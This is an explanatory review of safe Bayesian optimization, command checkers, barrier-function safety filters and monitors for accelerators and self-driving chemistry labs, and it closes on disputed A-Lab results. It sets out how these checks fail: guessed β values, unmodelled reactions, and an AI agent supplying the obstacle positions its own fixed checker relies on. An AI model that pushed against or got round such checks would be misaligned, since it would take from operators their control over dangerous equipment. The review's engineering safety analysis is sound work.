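With a length scale of 15 °C, the prediction for 61.6 °C is 9.2 bar with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar. Further from 60 °C, the standard deviation rises back towards 2 bar.

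SafeOpt allows a setting only if

mean + β × standard deviation ≤ limit

where β sets the degree of caution. With β = 2, the bound at 61.6 °C is 9.2 + 0.6 = 9.8 bar, so SafeOpt may try it. A setting with a mean of 9.5 bar and the same standard deviation has a bound of 10.1 bar. SafeOpt refuses it, even though the pressure would probably stay below the limit.

The whole algorithm runs as follows:

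1. Engineers supply at least one setting that they know is safe. This is the initial safe set.
2. The Gaussian process computes an upper and a lower bound for every setting from all measurements so far. A bound may tighten from one round to the next but never loosen.
3. Settings whose upper bound meets the limit join the safe set.
4. Within the safe set, the algorithm marks settings that could still turn out to be the best, and settings near the edge whose measurement could bring new ones into the set.
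5. It tries the marked setting with the widest gap between its bounds, adds the measurement to the data and returns to step 2.

Sui and colleagues' original version is stricter in step 3. It also requires a known maximum slope L. A new setting joins the safe set only if the bound at a setting already in the set, plus L times the distance between the two, is within the limit. For example, if the limit is 10 bar and the pressure rises by at most 0.5 bar per degree, a bound of 9.8 bar at one temperature allows the safe set to extend only 0.4 °C beyond it. Many later versions drop the slope and use the bound alone. The original also treats performance and safety as one quantity, whereas later versions model each limit separately.

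SafeOpt cannot jump over an unsafe region because its safe set grows outwards from the starting point. If the tank were safe below 65 °C and again above 75 °C, a search that began at 60 °C would never find the upper range, even if the best temperature were there.

### What the theorem assumes

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, every setting SafeOpt tries is safe. With the same probability, it eventually finds a setting almost as good as the best one it can reach. The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, that the measurement noise averages zero and stays within a known bound, and that the true function's slope never exceeds L. The most demanding assumption is a known bound B on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The norm grows as the function becomes larger or more jagged than the kernel suggests.

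The bound matters because it enters the formula for β. In the original theorem,

β² = 2B + 300 × γ × ln³(t/δ)

where t counts the rounds, δ is the accepted probability of failure and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about the function. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 1, β is at least 171 in the first round. The upper bound at 61.6 °C would then be about 60 bar instead of 9.8, and SafeOpt would allow nothing new. This is why people who use SafeOpt on real equipment choose a smaller β themselves.

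The length scale can also be wrong. If the right value for the tank is 7.5 °C instead of 15 °C, the standard deviation at 61.6 °C is about 0.6 bar. The upper bound is then 10.4 bar, so SafeOpt should have rejected the setting it allowed. If the remaining uncertainty is normally distributed, the chance of exceeding 10 bar is about 9% instead of 0.4%. The single measurement at 60 °C fits both length scales equally well, so it cannot reveal the mistake.

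The theorem also does not cover the transition from one setting to the next. Sui and colleagues restrict it to problems in which a decision does not change the state of the system for later decisions. A reactor, for example, can be safe at both its old and its new temperature and still overshoot the limit while moving between them.

### The experiments at PSI

SafeOpt has to check every combination of settings. With only ten possible currents for each of HIPA's 16 magnets, there would be 10 million billion combinations. Kirschner and colleagues therefore developed LineBO, which searches along one line at a time through the space of settings. At HIPA, the main version first tried small variations around the best known setting, two for each magnet, to find a promising direction. It then took ten measurements along that line and started again from the best point. Another version changed one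 magnet at a time.

Some versions also limited each step to 10% of the allowed range, because the accelerator's own feedback loops cannot follow abrupt changes. In the low-intensity tests, versions without this limit took about 1.5 times as long, since the machine needed more time to settle after each large step.

The researchers used β = 1, less cautious than in the tank example, but normally added a margin of 10% below each limit. With these settings, the tank's predicted mean plus one standard deviation could not exceed 9 bar. A prediction of 8.7 bar with a standard deviation of 0.3 bar would just qualify, and the real limit of 10 bar would still be more than four standard deviations above the mean.

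They compared LineBO with a version of LineBO that ignored the safety limits and with two standard search methods, Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES, which don't take such limits into account either. Nelder-Mead moves a small cluster of trial points towards better results. CMA-ES tries random settings around a promising one and adjusts how widely it spreads them.

| Test at HIPA | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
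| 5 magnets, low intensity | LineBO with limits | No interlock |
| | LineBO without limits | Interlock at step 19 |
| | Nelder-Mead | Violations at steps 2 to 4, interlock at step 12 |
| | CMA-ES | Violation at step 12, no interlock |
| 16 magnets, full intensity | LineBO with limits, main version | Two runs, no interlock |
| | LineBO with limits, one magnet at a time | Interlock, run ended after 110 steps |
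| | CMA-ES | Interlock, run ended after 50 steps |

The low-intensity beam had about 5% of the normal current, and the researchers deliberately detuned the magnets to leave room for improvement. CMA-ES and all versions of LineBO with limits reached similarly low losses, and the main version reached them fastest. At full intensity, the machine was already close to its best setting, so there was less to gain. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the main version matched or beat both CMA-ES and the human operators.

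The interlock during a supposedly safe run is the most instructive result. In the full-intensity tests, the researchers used no margin and merged all 224 limits into one signal by taking the largest at each moment. They suspect that this signal was too jagged for the model, or that noise pushed a monitor over a limit it was already close to. Without a margin, β = 1 allows settings with up to a 16% chance of exceeding the limit, by the model's estimate. The researchers recommend a larger margin and a shorter length scale in such cases.

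The two clean runs at full intensity used the same configuration without a margin, so they do not show that it was safe. By the calculation used for the ENEOS column, two successes rule out only an interlock probability above 78% per run. The safer configuration, which had a margin and separate limits, ran only at low intensity. Three of the four runs that ignored the limits ended in an interlock, which suggests that taking the limits into account prevents many violations. There were far too few runs to estimate how often the safe versions would fail.

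At SwissFEL, the 2019 version of the optimizer with a minimum pulse energy constraint stayed above that minimum, while the unconstrained version tried settings that produced energies well below it. After about 15 minutes, the constrained version had exceeded the energy that experts had previously reached with the help of a random search. Kirschner and colleagues attribute part of its speed to the constraint, which kept it from wasting time on poor settings. In a later SwissFEL test with 16 loss monitors, they observed no losses.

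Searching along lines also makes oversight easier. The software can plot the measurements, predictions and predicted safe range along the current line, and an operator can judge whether they look plausible. If the predicted curve is too smooth for the data, the operator can shorten the length scale before the search continues. Checking a plot is easier than judging 16 magnet currents at once, although each plot shows only a small fraction of the settings the software could choose.

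### Why common practice voids the guarantee

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues object in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that, as far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theorem's β with a guess, usually 2, 3 or 4. The theorem does not cover a guessed β, so these systems have no guarantee. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review of 110 hardware studies, finds that most practical applications still use a constant β.

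To see whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a known roughness of 10. With β = 2, the true function went outside the model's bounds at one or more points in 27% of data sets on average. They then ran SafeOpt with β = 2 on one function 10,000 times, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs.

They also tested a version with a correct β, called Real-β-SafeOpt, which uses a newer formula that sets β to B plus a term for the noise. For a function with a roughness of 10, β is therefore at least 10, five times the customary value. None of the 10,000 runs on the same function violated the limit with the correct B, compared with 1,338 when B was set too low, at 2.5.

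Using the correct B is hard because nobody knows how to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge. Measurements can prove that a function is at least so rough, but not that it is no rougher, since a spike could lie between two measured settings. An owner might choose a very large B to be safe, but then the search often cannot begin. The averages over all 100 functions show the trade-off:

| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation on the worst function | Final performance |
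|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30% | 0 | 0 | 82% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68% | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 91% |

On the performance scale, 0% is the safety limit and 100% is the best possible value. The gap between average performance and performance on the worst function matters because an owner does not know in advance which function the plant resembles.

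SafeOpt's users can object that these functions are artificial and have a single input, and that a fixed β has worked well on real robots and machines. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a guessed β can be useful, but they call the result cautious rather than safe optimization. They also point out that finding a good β by trial and error requires trials in which errors are acceptable. Cautious optimization may be enough for an accelerator with a reliable interlock. For a vessel that could burst, violations in 4% of runs would place a heavy demand on the relief valve, and the owner could not use the theorem's failure probability in a layer of protection analysis.

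### Repairs

The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' own repair, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). It removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. A new setting is safe if

measured value + E + L × distance ≤ limit

where E is the largest possible measurement error and L is again the steepest possible slope. For the tank, take the measurement of 9.2 bar, an error of at most 0.1 bar and a slope of at most 0.4 bar per degree. Every temperature within 1.75 °C of the measured one is then safe. The proof takes one line, because the true pressure cannot exceed 9.3 bar at 60 °C and cannot rise faster than the slope allows. The Gaussian process still decides which of the safe settings to try, so a poor β or length scale can slow the search but cannot make it unsafe.

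LoSBO's assumptions are also easier to check. A process engineer can discuss how many bar a degree of heating could add and estimate this slope from a simulation, but could hardly say whether an RKHS norm is below 10. The slope can still be wrong, for example if a side reaction starts at 61 °C. Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the known test functions and added 10%, so LoSBO's zero violations follow from the setup and do not show that owners can find the right slope for a real plant. They also have not proved that LoSBO finds the best reachable setting, although it did well in their tests.

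Other researchers keep B but try to estimate it rather than guess it. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data collected during the search, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves a safety theorem for a method that deliberately overestimates it. These methods still need assumptions about untried settings, because their data come only from settings already tried. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) takes the stricter view that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently be shown to be safe in practice as long as their safety depends on such a bound.

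A third approach accepts some violations and controls how often they occur. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) does this without needing a bound on roughness. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) explains how the method adjusts β according to a running score. If the permitted rate is 1%, one violation raises the score as much as 99 clean trials lower it, and a higher score makes the search more conservative. *VABO* (2021) instead gives the search a budget for violations, on the grounds that many industrial systems tolerate small, short ones. Either method could suit a limit on product quality or cooling-water temperature, but not a limit that the plant must never exceed, because the score rises only after a violation and VABO's budget permits violations.

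### Violations on other equipment

Published counts of constraint violations in real plants are scarce, and recent accelerator papers focus more on speed and beam quality. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) cites one of the few figures, about 80% fewer violations than the comparison method when safe Bayesian optimization tuned an isotope-separation system.

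Safe methods do not always have fewer violations. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) tuned the controller of a motor-driven linear axis, a common part of machine tools. In simulation, when SafeOpt adjusted its own length scales, it broke the limits more often than an ordinary constrained method. SafeOpt tries settings near the edge of the safe set to expand it, so errors in its model are more likely to lead to violations. Fixing the length scales reduced the violations but slowed the search. The researchers chose the ordinary method for the real axis and added separate safety measures. Stenger and colleagues note that wrong model parameters caused violations in a 2019 study, and that many later studies kept these parameters fixed.

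Operators of other accelerators also rely on simple limits outside the model. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a tool at the Japanese collider SuperKEKB that widens its search region gradually and moves to each new setting in small steps to avoid triggering a beam abort. In *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026), Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues used a simulation to set the focusing magnets at TRIUMF, a Canadian laboratory, and left only the steering to Bayesian optimization. The search needed four to six times fewer iterations than one that tuned both. Limits on each device, on how fast settings could change and on beam loss applied throughout.

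### When the equipment drifts

SafeOpt's safe set can only grow, which is reasonable if the plant never changes. But a plant can drift, as the gain did in the X-15's controller. Suppose deposits in the tank's vent raise the pressure at every temperature by 0.05 bar a week. The setting that SafeOpt allowed at 9.2 bar reaches the limit after 16 weeks but is still in the safe set.

New measurements correct this only slowly, because the model gives old and new measurements the same weight. If 20 old measurements at one temperature average 9.2 bar and a new one is 10.0 bar, the average rises only to 9.24 bar. The standard deviation is also small after so many measurements, so the model is most confident about the settings where it has the most outdated data.

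One remedy is to give measurements less weight as they age. *An optimization method to compensate accelerator performance drifts* (2022) models the drift as a random walk, and *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) builds time into the kernel. The standard deviation then grows until someone measures again. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.45 bar in the tank, the upper bound rises from 9.8 to 10.1 bar and the setting leaves the safe set. Eventually even the starting point can drop out, so the plant needs a fallback setting that engineers have justified without the model. They also have to estimate how fast the plant drifts, because too low a rate leaves settings in the safe set that are no longer safe, while too high a rate may shrink the set until the search stops.

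The other remedy is to discard old data when something has changed. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) compares expected and observed performance and starts to adapt when they differ too much. This method needs no drift rate, but it responds only after a change appears in the measurements, and by then the plant may already have exceeded a limit.

LoSBO has the same weakness, since its safe set also never shrinks. An engineer who can estimate the fastest possible drift could add a term for the age of each measurement. If the pressure could drift by at most 0.05 bar a week, the reading of 9.2 bar at 60 °C, with its error of 0.1 bar, would justify staying at that temperature for 14 weeks. After that, the setting would no longer count as safe without a new measurement. Operators would have a deadline for measuring again that they could check without understanding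 the optimizer.

At HIPA, feedback loops held the beam steady during the experiments, so the model did not have to handle much drift. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (Leon, Rivera Orona and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step method used at the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center. Bayesian optimization was used only to find a good starting region. The method then switched to extremum seeking, which keeps varying the settings slightly and follows whatever improves the result. The combination cut beam losses at the end of the accelerator by about 25%, and it avoids the large, abrupt changes that ordinary Bayesian optimization can make. But extremum seeking does not track the safe set, so a plant that uses it still needs a separate check on its limits.

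## Robot collisions at the Hein Lab and the checking of commands

Safe Bayesian optimization checks whether a setting is safe, but not whether the steps leading to it are. In a laboratory run by robots, a normally harmless command can do damage at the wrong moment. At the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, a robot arm carries vials to a machine that doses powders behind a glass door. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024) report in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* that the door has broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. A researcher from the lab also told them about driving the arm into nearby equipment.

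Human programming errors caused these accidents, and no AI had chosen the commands. But the Hein Lab is a self-driving laboratory, in which software chooses experiments, robots carry them out, and the results determine which experiments come next. A script has to turn each choice into device commands, and an error in that script can send a robot arm into a closed door even when an optimizer has chosen the dose.

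The lab already had some protection. The hotplate enforces its own maximum temperature, and some scripts reject doses above 10 mg. But a limit inside one device cannot prevent a collision between two devices, and programmers had scattered their own checks through the scripts, which made it easy to forget one.

### Preconditions and postconditions

RABIT is a program that intercepts each command before it reaches a device. It keeps a record of the laboratory's state, such as which doors are open and whether the gripper holds a vial. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true afterwards:

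| Action | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm into a device | The device's door is open | The arm is inside the device |
| Pick up a vial | The gripper is empty | The gripper holds a vial |
| Put down a vial | The gripper holds a vial | The gripper is empty |

RABIT handles each command as follows:

1. It compares the preconditions with the recorded state. If one is false, it stops the experiment and alerts the user.
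2. If the command moves an arm, RABIT checks the whole path for collisions in a simulator. Without a simulator, it checks only the destination.
3. The device carries out the command, and RABIT asks all devices for their actual state.
4. If the actual state differs from the expected one, RABIT assumes a malfunction and stops the experiment.

The preconditions come from eleven general rules. An arm may not enter a closed device, a door may not close on an arm, and a device with a door may run only while the door is shut. Other rules forbid moving to an occupied place, picking up a second object, heating an empty container or pouring through a stopper. The last rule sets a maximum for values such as temperature and stirring speed. The Hein Lab added four rules of its own, including one that allows only containers with a stopper in the centrifuge.

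Wattoo and colleagues derived the rules from three months of recorded commands, the lab's scripts and its researchers. Where the records conflicted with what the researchers said about safety, the team followed the researchers. This was sensible, because a safety rule and a habit look the same in a record of past commands.

Testing RABIT means trying dangerous commands, so the team worked in three stages. They began with a simulator, which represents each device as a box and in which collisions do no damage. They then used a testbed with two inexpensive robot arms and imitation devices, some made of cardboard, before moving to the real equipment. RABIT adds about 0.03 seconds to each command, or about 2 seconds when it runs with the simulator, mostly because of the simulator's graphical interface.

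### Sixteen deliberate bugs

RABIT caught every violation when the team broke each rule on purpose. In a harder test, a colleague imitated a careless programmer by adding 16 bugs to the testbed's scripts, deleting commands, reordering them or changing coordinates. RABIT caught 8 at first and 12 after the team modified it. The simulator caught one more, bringing the total to 13 of the 16, or 81%. There were no false alarms.

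The 12 bugs that RABIT caught without the simulator included all six that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would merely have wasted chemicals. The rise from 8 to 12 is weak evidence that RABIT would catch more new bugs, because the team improved RABIT using the same bugs it then counted. Even if the 16 bugs had been a random sample, catching 13 would be consistent with a true detection rate from about 54% to 96%. Wattoo and colleagues also warn against treating the share caught as the chance of catching a bug in practice.

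In one case that RABIT missed, the two arms collided because each used its own coordinate system. Converting both to a common system left an average error of 3 cm, so the team instead let only one arm move at a time or put a virtual wall between them. In another, a changed coordinate sent the gripper too low, and the vial it was holding broke on the platform because RABIT had allowed for the size of the arm but not the vial. The team fixed this by including the vial in the arm's dimensions.

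RABIT also failed to detect that a command to pick up a vial had been deleted, and the arm went through the rest of the experiment with an empty gripper. The gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored it, so RABIT could not tell whether it held anything.

In another case, the script sent an arm to a position it could not reach. The arm skipped the move without reporting an error, and RABIT raised no alarm. If a programmer routes the arm from A to C through B to avoid an obstacle, and a typing error puts B out of reach, the arm goes straight from A to C and hits the obstacle. The simulator caught this bug because it checks the path the arm would actually take. The false valve indication at Milford Haven misled the operators in a similar way.

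### When stopping is dangerous

RABIT stops the whole experiment at the first violation, as the Hein Lab recommended. Wattoo and colleagues point out that this can be dangerous, because an arm that stops while holding a volatile substance may be in someone's way. Halting a script also may not switch off a hotplate that an earlier command turned on. The safe response depends on the step, so engineers have to work it out in advance. For example, the arm may need to put down a vial before stopping, or a reaction may need continued cooling.

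The checker can also contain errors. A Hein Lab researcher needed about three hours to write the description of the equipment that RABIT uses, and the team spent another four hours debugging it. One mistake was a minus sign in a coordinate, which can make an occupied place look free. The description therefore needs the same change control as the scripts it is used to check. Once the description was correct, RABIT caught every unsafe command the researcher tried on the real equipment. The researcher recommended RABIT for training new students but wanted it to handle complex setups better before using it for full workflows.

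### Control barrier functions

RABIT's yes-or-no rules suit doors and grippers but work less well for temperatures. A rule that forbids more than 100 °C still permits full heating at 99 °C, so the tank may overshoot. A control barrier function instead restricts how fast a process may approach its limit. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes using such functions in self-driving laboratories as safety filters, which check each of a controller's commands and change or block the unsafe ones.

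Engineers first define a function h of the process state x that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. For a temperature limit, h can simply be the number of degrees left. They also need a model of how the state changes:

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) × u

Here f(x) is what the process does by itself, and g(x) × u is the effect of the command u. A command is acceptable if the model predicts that

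dh/dt + γ × h ≥ 0

The constant γ sets how fast the margin may shrink. If every command meets this condition and the model is right, h never falls below h(0) × e^(−γt). This bound never reaches zero, so a process that starts inside the boundary stays inside.

When the AI requests a command u_AI, the filter sends the closest acceptable one:

u* = the acceptable u with the smallest (u − u_AI)²

An acceptable request therefore passes unchanged, and an unacceptable one receives the smallest correction that makes it acceptable.

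Suppose the heated tank has to stay below 100 °C and is now at 95 °C, so h = 5. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the margin may shrink by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 °C a minute. If the AI commands heating of 2 °C a minute, the filter reduces it to 0.5, but a command of 0.3 passes unchanged. At 99 °C, the maximum is 0.1 °C a minute. A tank that starts at 95 °C and always heats as fast as the filter allows reaches 98.2 °C after ten minutes and keeps approaching 100 °C without reaching it.

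Suppose a reaction that the model leaves out adds 1 °C a minute. At 95 °C the filter still permits heating of 0.5 °C a minute, so the tank warms by 1.5 °C a minute. If the AI keeps requesting the maximum heat, the tank passes 100 °C after about four minutes. Even with no heating, it would reach 100 °C in five. Above 100 °C the filter requires cooling. If the equipment can cool the tank by 1 °C a minute, the temperature eventually settles at 110 °C. If the equipment can only heat, no command meets the filter's condition and the temperature keeps rising.

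The proof is still correct, but it applies to the model and not to the tank. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) likewise warns that a standard barrier function can fail when there are unmodelled dynamics. Under the theory in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018), if the disturbance is bounded, the process stays within a somewhat larger region. In the tank, a disturbance of 1 °C a minute, divided by γ = 0.1, enlarges the region by 10 °C. An engineer who is sure of that bound can keep the real temperature below 100 °C by setting the filter's limit to 90 °C, though the tank then runs cooler. But many reactions speed up as they get hotter, so a bound measured at 90 °C may not hold at 100 °C.

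A larger γ also reduces the excess. With γ = 1, the same reaction would push the tank only 1 °C over the limit, but the filter would let the tank heat by 5 °C a minute at 95 °C. A steam coil that stays hot after its valve closes could then push the tank past the limit by itself. *Safe-SDL* therefore advises choosing γ to match what the equipment can physically do.

Unlike RABIT, the filter lets the experiment continue, which avoids the dangers of a sudden stop. But it can spoil the results if the record shows the heating rate the AI requested instead of the one the tank received, so the laboratory should log both. Frequent corrections would be an early sign that the AI is pushing against the limits.

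### Operating domains and transactions

*Safe-SDL* adds two further protections to the filter. The first is an operational design domain, which lists the conditions under which a system may act. The term comes from the regulation of self-driving cars. Each condition is written as c(x) ≤ 0. For the tank's limit, c is the temperature minus 100. Other conditions can cover incompatible chemicals, zones closed to robots and the order of steps.

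The safe region for the barrier function should contain only states from which the equipment can still stay within the domain. A tank at 99 °C with a strong reaction under way meets the temperature condition, but perhaps no command can keep it within the domain.

The other protection treats each operation as a transaction, like a bank transfer that either goes through completely or not at all. The software records the request, reserves the equipment and simulates the whole operation. It then checks the simulated path against the limits, and the devices act only if the path passes. Sensors monitor the operation, which stops if it departs too far from the prediction. Finally, the software confirms the result and releases the equipment.

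This monitoring could catch the unmodelled reaction, since the tank would warm by 1.5 °C a minute instead of the predicted 0.5. The simulation would miss it if it used the same model as the barrier function. A reaction missing from the model or a stuck temperature sensor could defeat several of the layers that *Safe-SDL* describes as independent, though not a relief valve. A chemical reaction is harder to reverse than a bank transfer, so "rolling back" may only mean moving to another safe state.

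*Safe-SDL* would let a system work with less supervision after enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. By the rule used for the ENEOS column, 300 operations without an incident rule out only failure probabilities above about 1% per operation. A 1% risk might be acceptable when a failure would spill dye, but not when it could burst a vessel.

### How far the proposals have been tested

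*Safe-SDL* contains no measurements of how often its own protections worked. In its most detailed example, an AI proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the AI adds the catalyst over 30 minutes instead. The example illustrates the method well, but without measured temperatures it is not evidence that the method works. There is stronger evidence that such protections are necessary, including language models' failures on LabSafety Bench, a test of laboratory safety knowledge.

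*Safe-SDL* attributes the example to UniLabOS, a real operating system for automated laboratories. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes four working installations. One is a synthesis station that made 5.3 g of a product in a two-step reaction, but the paper mentions no averted runaway there. The closest thing to a safety intervention happened in an installation that splits water with electricity. When the dissolved solids in the water surged, the software switched the cell to a gentler operating mode to protect the catalyst. This worked on real equipment, but the software switched between two preset modes and did not test a barrier function.

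Some of the same researchers returned to the subject in October 2026. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a monitor that combines temperature, contact force and distance from glassware into one margin:

margin = min[(T_max − T)/s_T, (F_max − F)/s_F, (d − d_min)/s_d]

Dividing by the constants s_T, s_F and s_d makes the three terms comparable. If a tank is 5 °C below its limit and s_T is 10 °C, the first term is 0.5. If the gripper is 1 newton below its maximum force and s_F is 5 newtons, the second is 0.2. With plenty of distance, the margin is the smallest term, 0.2, and the monitor would block further actions if the engineers required at least 0.25. It would also act when sensor data are missing or out of date, and keep running while the laboratory waits for a reaction. Zhang and colleagues have built the basic control software, but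 the hardware tests and safety statistics are still to come. They also state that the monitor cannot handle unknown reactions.

Google has tested the simulate-then-execute step on a real machine. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a pipetting robot and required every block of commands to pass a simulation before the robot moved. When the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough, the simulation rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long. The agent used seven tips instead.

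The simulation tracked volumes and shapes but not how liquids flow. In a series of dilutions that should have halved the dye at each step, about 70% carried over because dense dye stayed at the bottom of the wells. In another experiment, dye clinging to the inside of the tips added about 40% to a measured amount. The simulation had approved both procedures, and the errors showed up only in the measurements. With dye and water, the errors only wasted time, but a 40% error in the amount of a reactive chemical could be dangerous. Delley and colleagues report no statistics on how many unsafe commands the simulation caught or missed.

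Other groups have built checks closer to RABIT's:

- *LabEvolver* (2026) checks each action of an AI agent on a physical platform and, for example, blocks it from taking a pH meter while the arm still holds a test tube.
- *LabGuard* (2026) translates written laboratory rules into automatic checks, so far only in simulation.
- *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that chose measurements on a real chemical analyser. It could not control the instrument directly or change the limits that researchers had approved, and laboratory software validated and logged every request.

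In the most demanding of these tests, the agent rewrote its own programs. Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LabApprentice*, let a coding agent pour, heat and measure liquids with a real robot arm and store the programs it wrote for later runs. Over five runs of one task, it learned to stop pouring 0.8 g short of the target, and later 1.2 g, because liquid kept arriving after the stop. The agent could change all these programs, but every arm movement had to pass through another program that it could not change. That program blocked movements that were too fast, went beyond the joints' limits or took the arm too low, but never blocked a command to stop.

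However, the learning part and the fixed part were not fully separate. The fixed program also kept the arm out of boxes drawn around obstacles, but the agent supplied those boxes. If the agent misjudged where a beaker stood, the check would use the same wrong position. It would be safer to draw the boxes from a map that people maintain or from a separate camera. The fixed checks also did not prevent all damage. An operator stopped one run, which had started without any stored programs, after the agent cracked a mould.

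### Chemist Eye and the people in the room

RABIT does not account for people near the robots. When Wattoo and colleagues visited another laboratory at the university, its staff said they had stopped using safety sensors because of false alarms and malfunctions. In *Chemist Eye*, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to protect people near robots at the University of Liverpool, where three mobile robots with flammable lithium batteries share a laboratory with chemists. The system uses cameras and a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images, to look for missing lab coats, people on the floor and hot spots. It then warns people and can move the robots away.

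The team replayed recordings from the laboratory in simulation because setting fires and having people lie in front of moving robots would have been too dangerous. Accuracy depended heavily on how the questions were worded. When asked only whether a person was wearing a lab coat, the better of two models was right 74% of the time. When the team asked several questions and searched the answers for key words, the model's accuracy rose to 97.5%. The same approach was 97% accurate at recognizing people who were kneeling, crawling or lying down.

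Accuracy fell on a harder set of 900 images with up to three people, some partly hidden:

| Method | People on the floor recognized | Standing people recognized | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 98% | 75% | 18 s |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 97% | 83% | 12 s |
| YOLOv8-pose, a conventional vision model | 63% | 98% | 0.009 s |

The language models miss few accidents but often mistake a standing person for an injured one. If LLaVA-Phi3 checked one standing person continuously, it would process 300 images an hour and raise about 50 false alarms, roughly eight times the recommended hourly total for a plant operator. The rate might be lower in a real laboratory, which may have fewer hidden people than the test images, and the software could reduce it by waiting for several detections in a row before raising an alarm. Without such a change, staff would probably switch the software off, as laboratory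 staff in British Columbia did with their sensors.

Chemist Eye also asked the models where to send the three robots after an accident or a fire. Given only a map, the models found acceptable positions in 2 to 6 of 10 trials, and sometimes sent a robot towards the fire. In the best setup for accidents, ordinary software first removed the positions too close to people or hazards, and LLaVA-7B then succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, which is the 95% in the paper's summary. Much of the safety in that setup therefore came from a fixed rule. LLaVA-Phi3, choosing from the same remaining positions, succeeded in only 8 of 20 accident trials.

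Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions on their own, and they keep fire alarms and emergency shut-offs as the main protection. The infrared camera can report a hot spot in about 0.3 seconds, but burning solvent can spread within seconds, before the robots reach a safe place, so the team sees early warnings to people as the system's main use in such emergencies.

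## The A-Lab's disputed materials and the checking of results

A self-driving laboratory can carry out every command safely and still report a wrong result. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind, announced that their A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Chemistry World (2024) puts the pace at 21 experiments a day. Other chemists then argued that the software had misidentified much of what came out of the furnaces, and the team corrected its paper in January 2026.

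### How the A-Lab works

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They picked compounds that the database marked as theoretical and that calculations predicted to be stable or very nearly stable. They then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in recipes extracted from more than 24,000 publications, which left 432 candidates. Of the 146 expected to survive in air, the team kept those with readily available ingredients.

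For each target, a model trained on published syntheses looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five recipes based on them. A second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and placed it in an X-ray diffractometer for eight minutes.

Crystals scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. The peaks' positions depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend largely on which elements sit where. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated ones to identify the compounds in the powder. The software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and took the most common answer. A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. It calculated the pattern the proposed compounds would produce, then adjusted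 details such as their proportions until it matched the measured one as closely as possible.

If the target made up more than half of the powder, the A-Lab counted the attempt as a success and moved on. Otherwise, a program called ARROWS3 used the compounds found so far to propose different ingredients. This improved the yield of nine targets, six of which the first recipes had not produced at all. The interpretation of the X-ray patterns therefore determined both what the laboratory reported and what it tried next.

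### Ordered predictions and disordered compounds

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days of publication. He told VentureBeat, in *AI meets materials science*, that some of the calculated patterns were "utterly, completely different" from the data. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University for a full re-analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, conclude that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found four kinds of problem among the 36 compounds that supposedly made up more than half of their samples:

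| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits too poorly to prove anything | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The compound was already in the main database of known crystals | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one problem, and only one had none.

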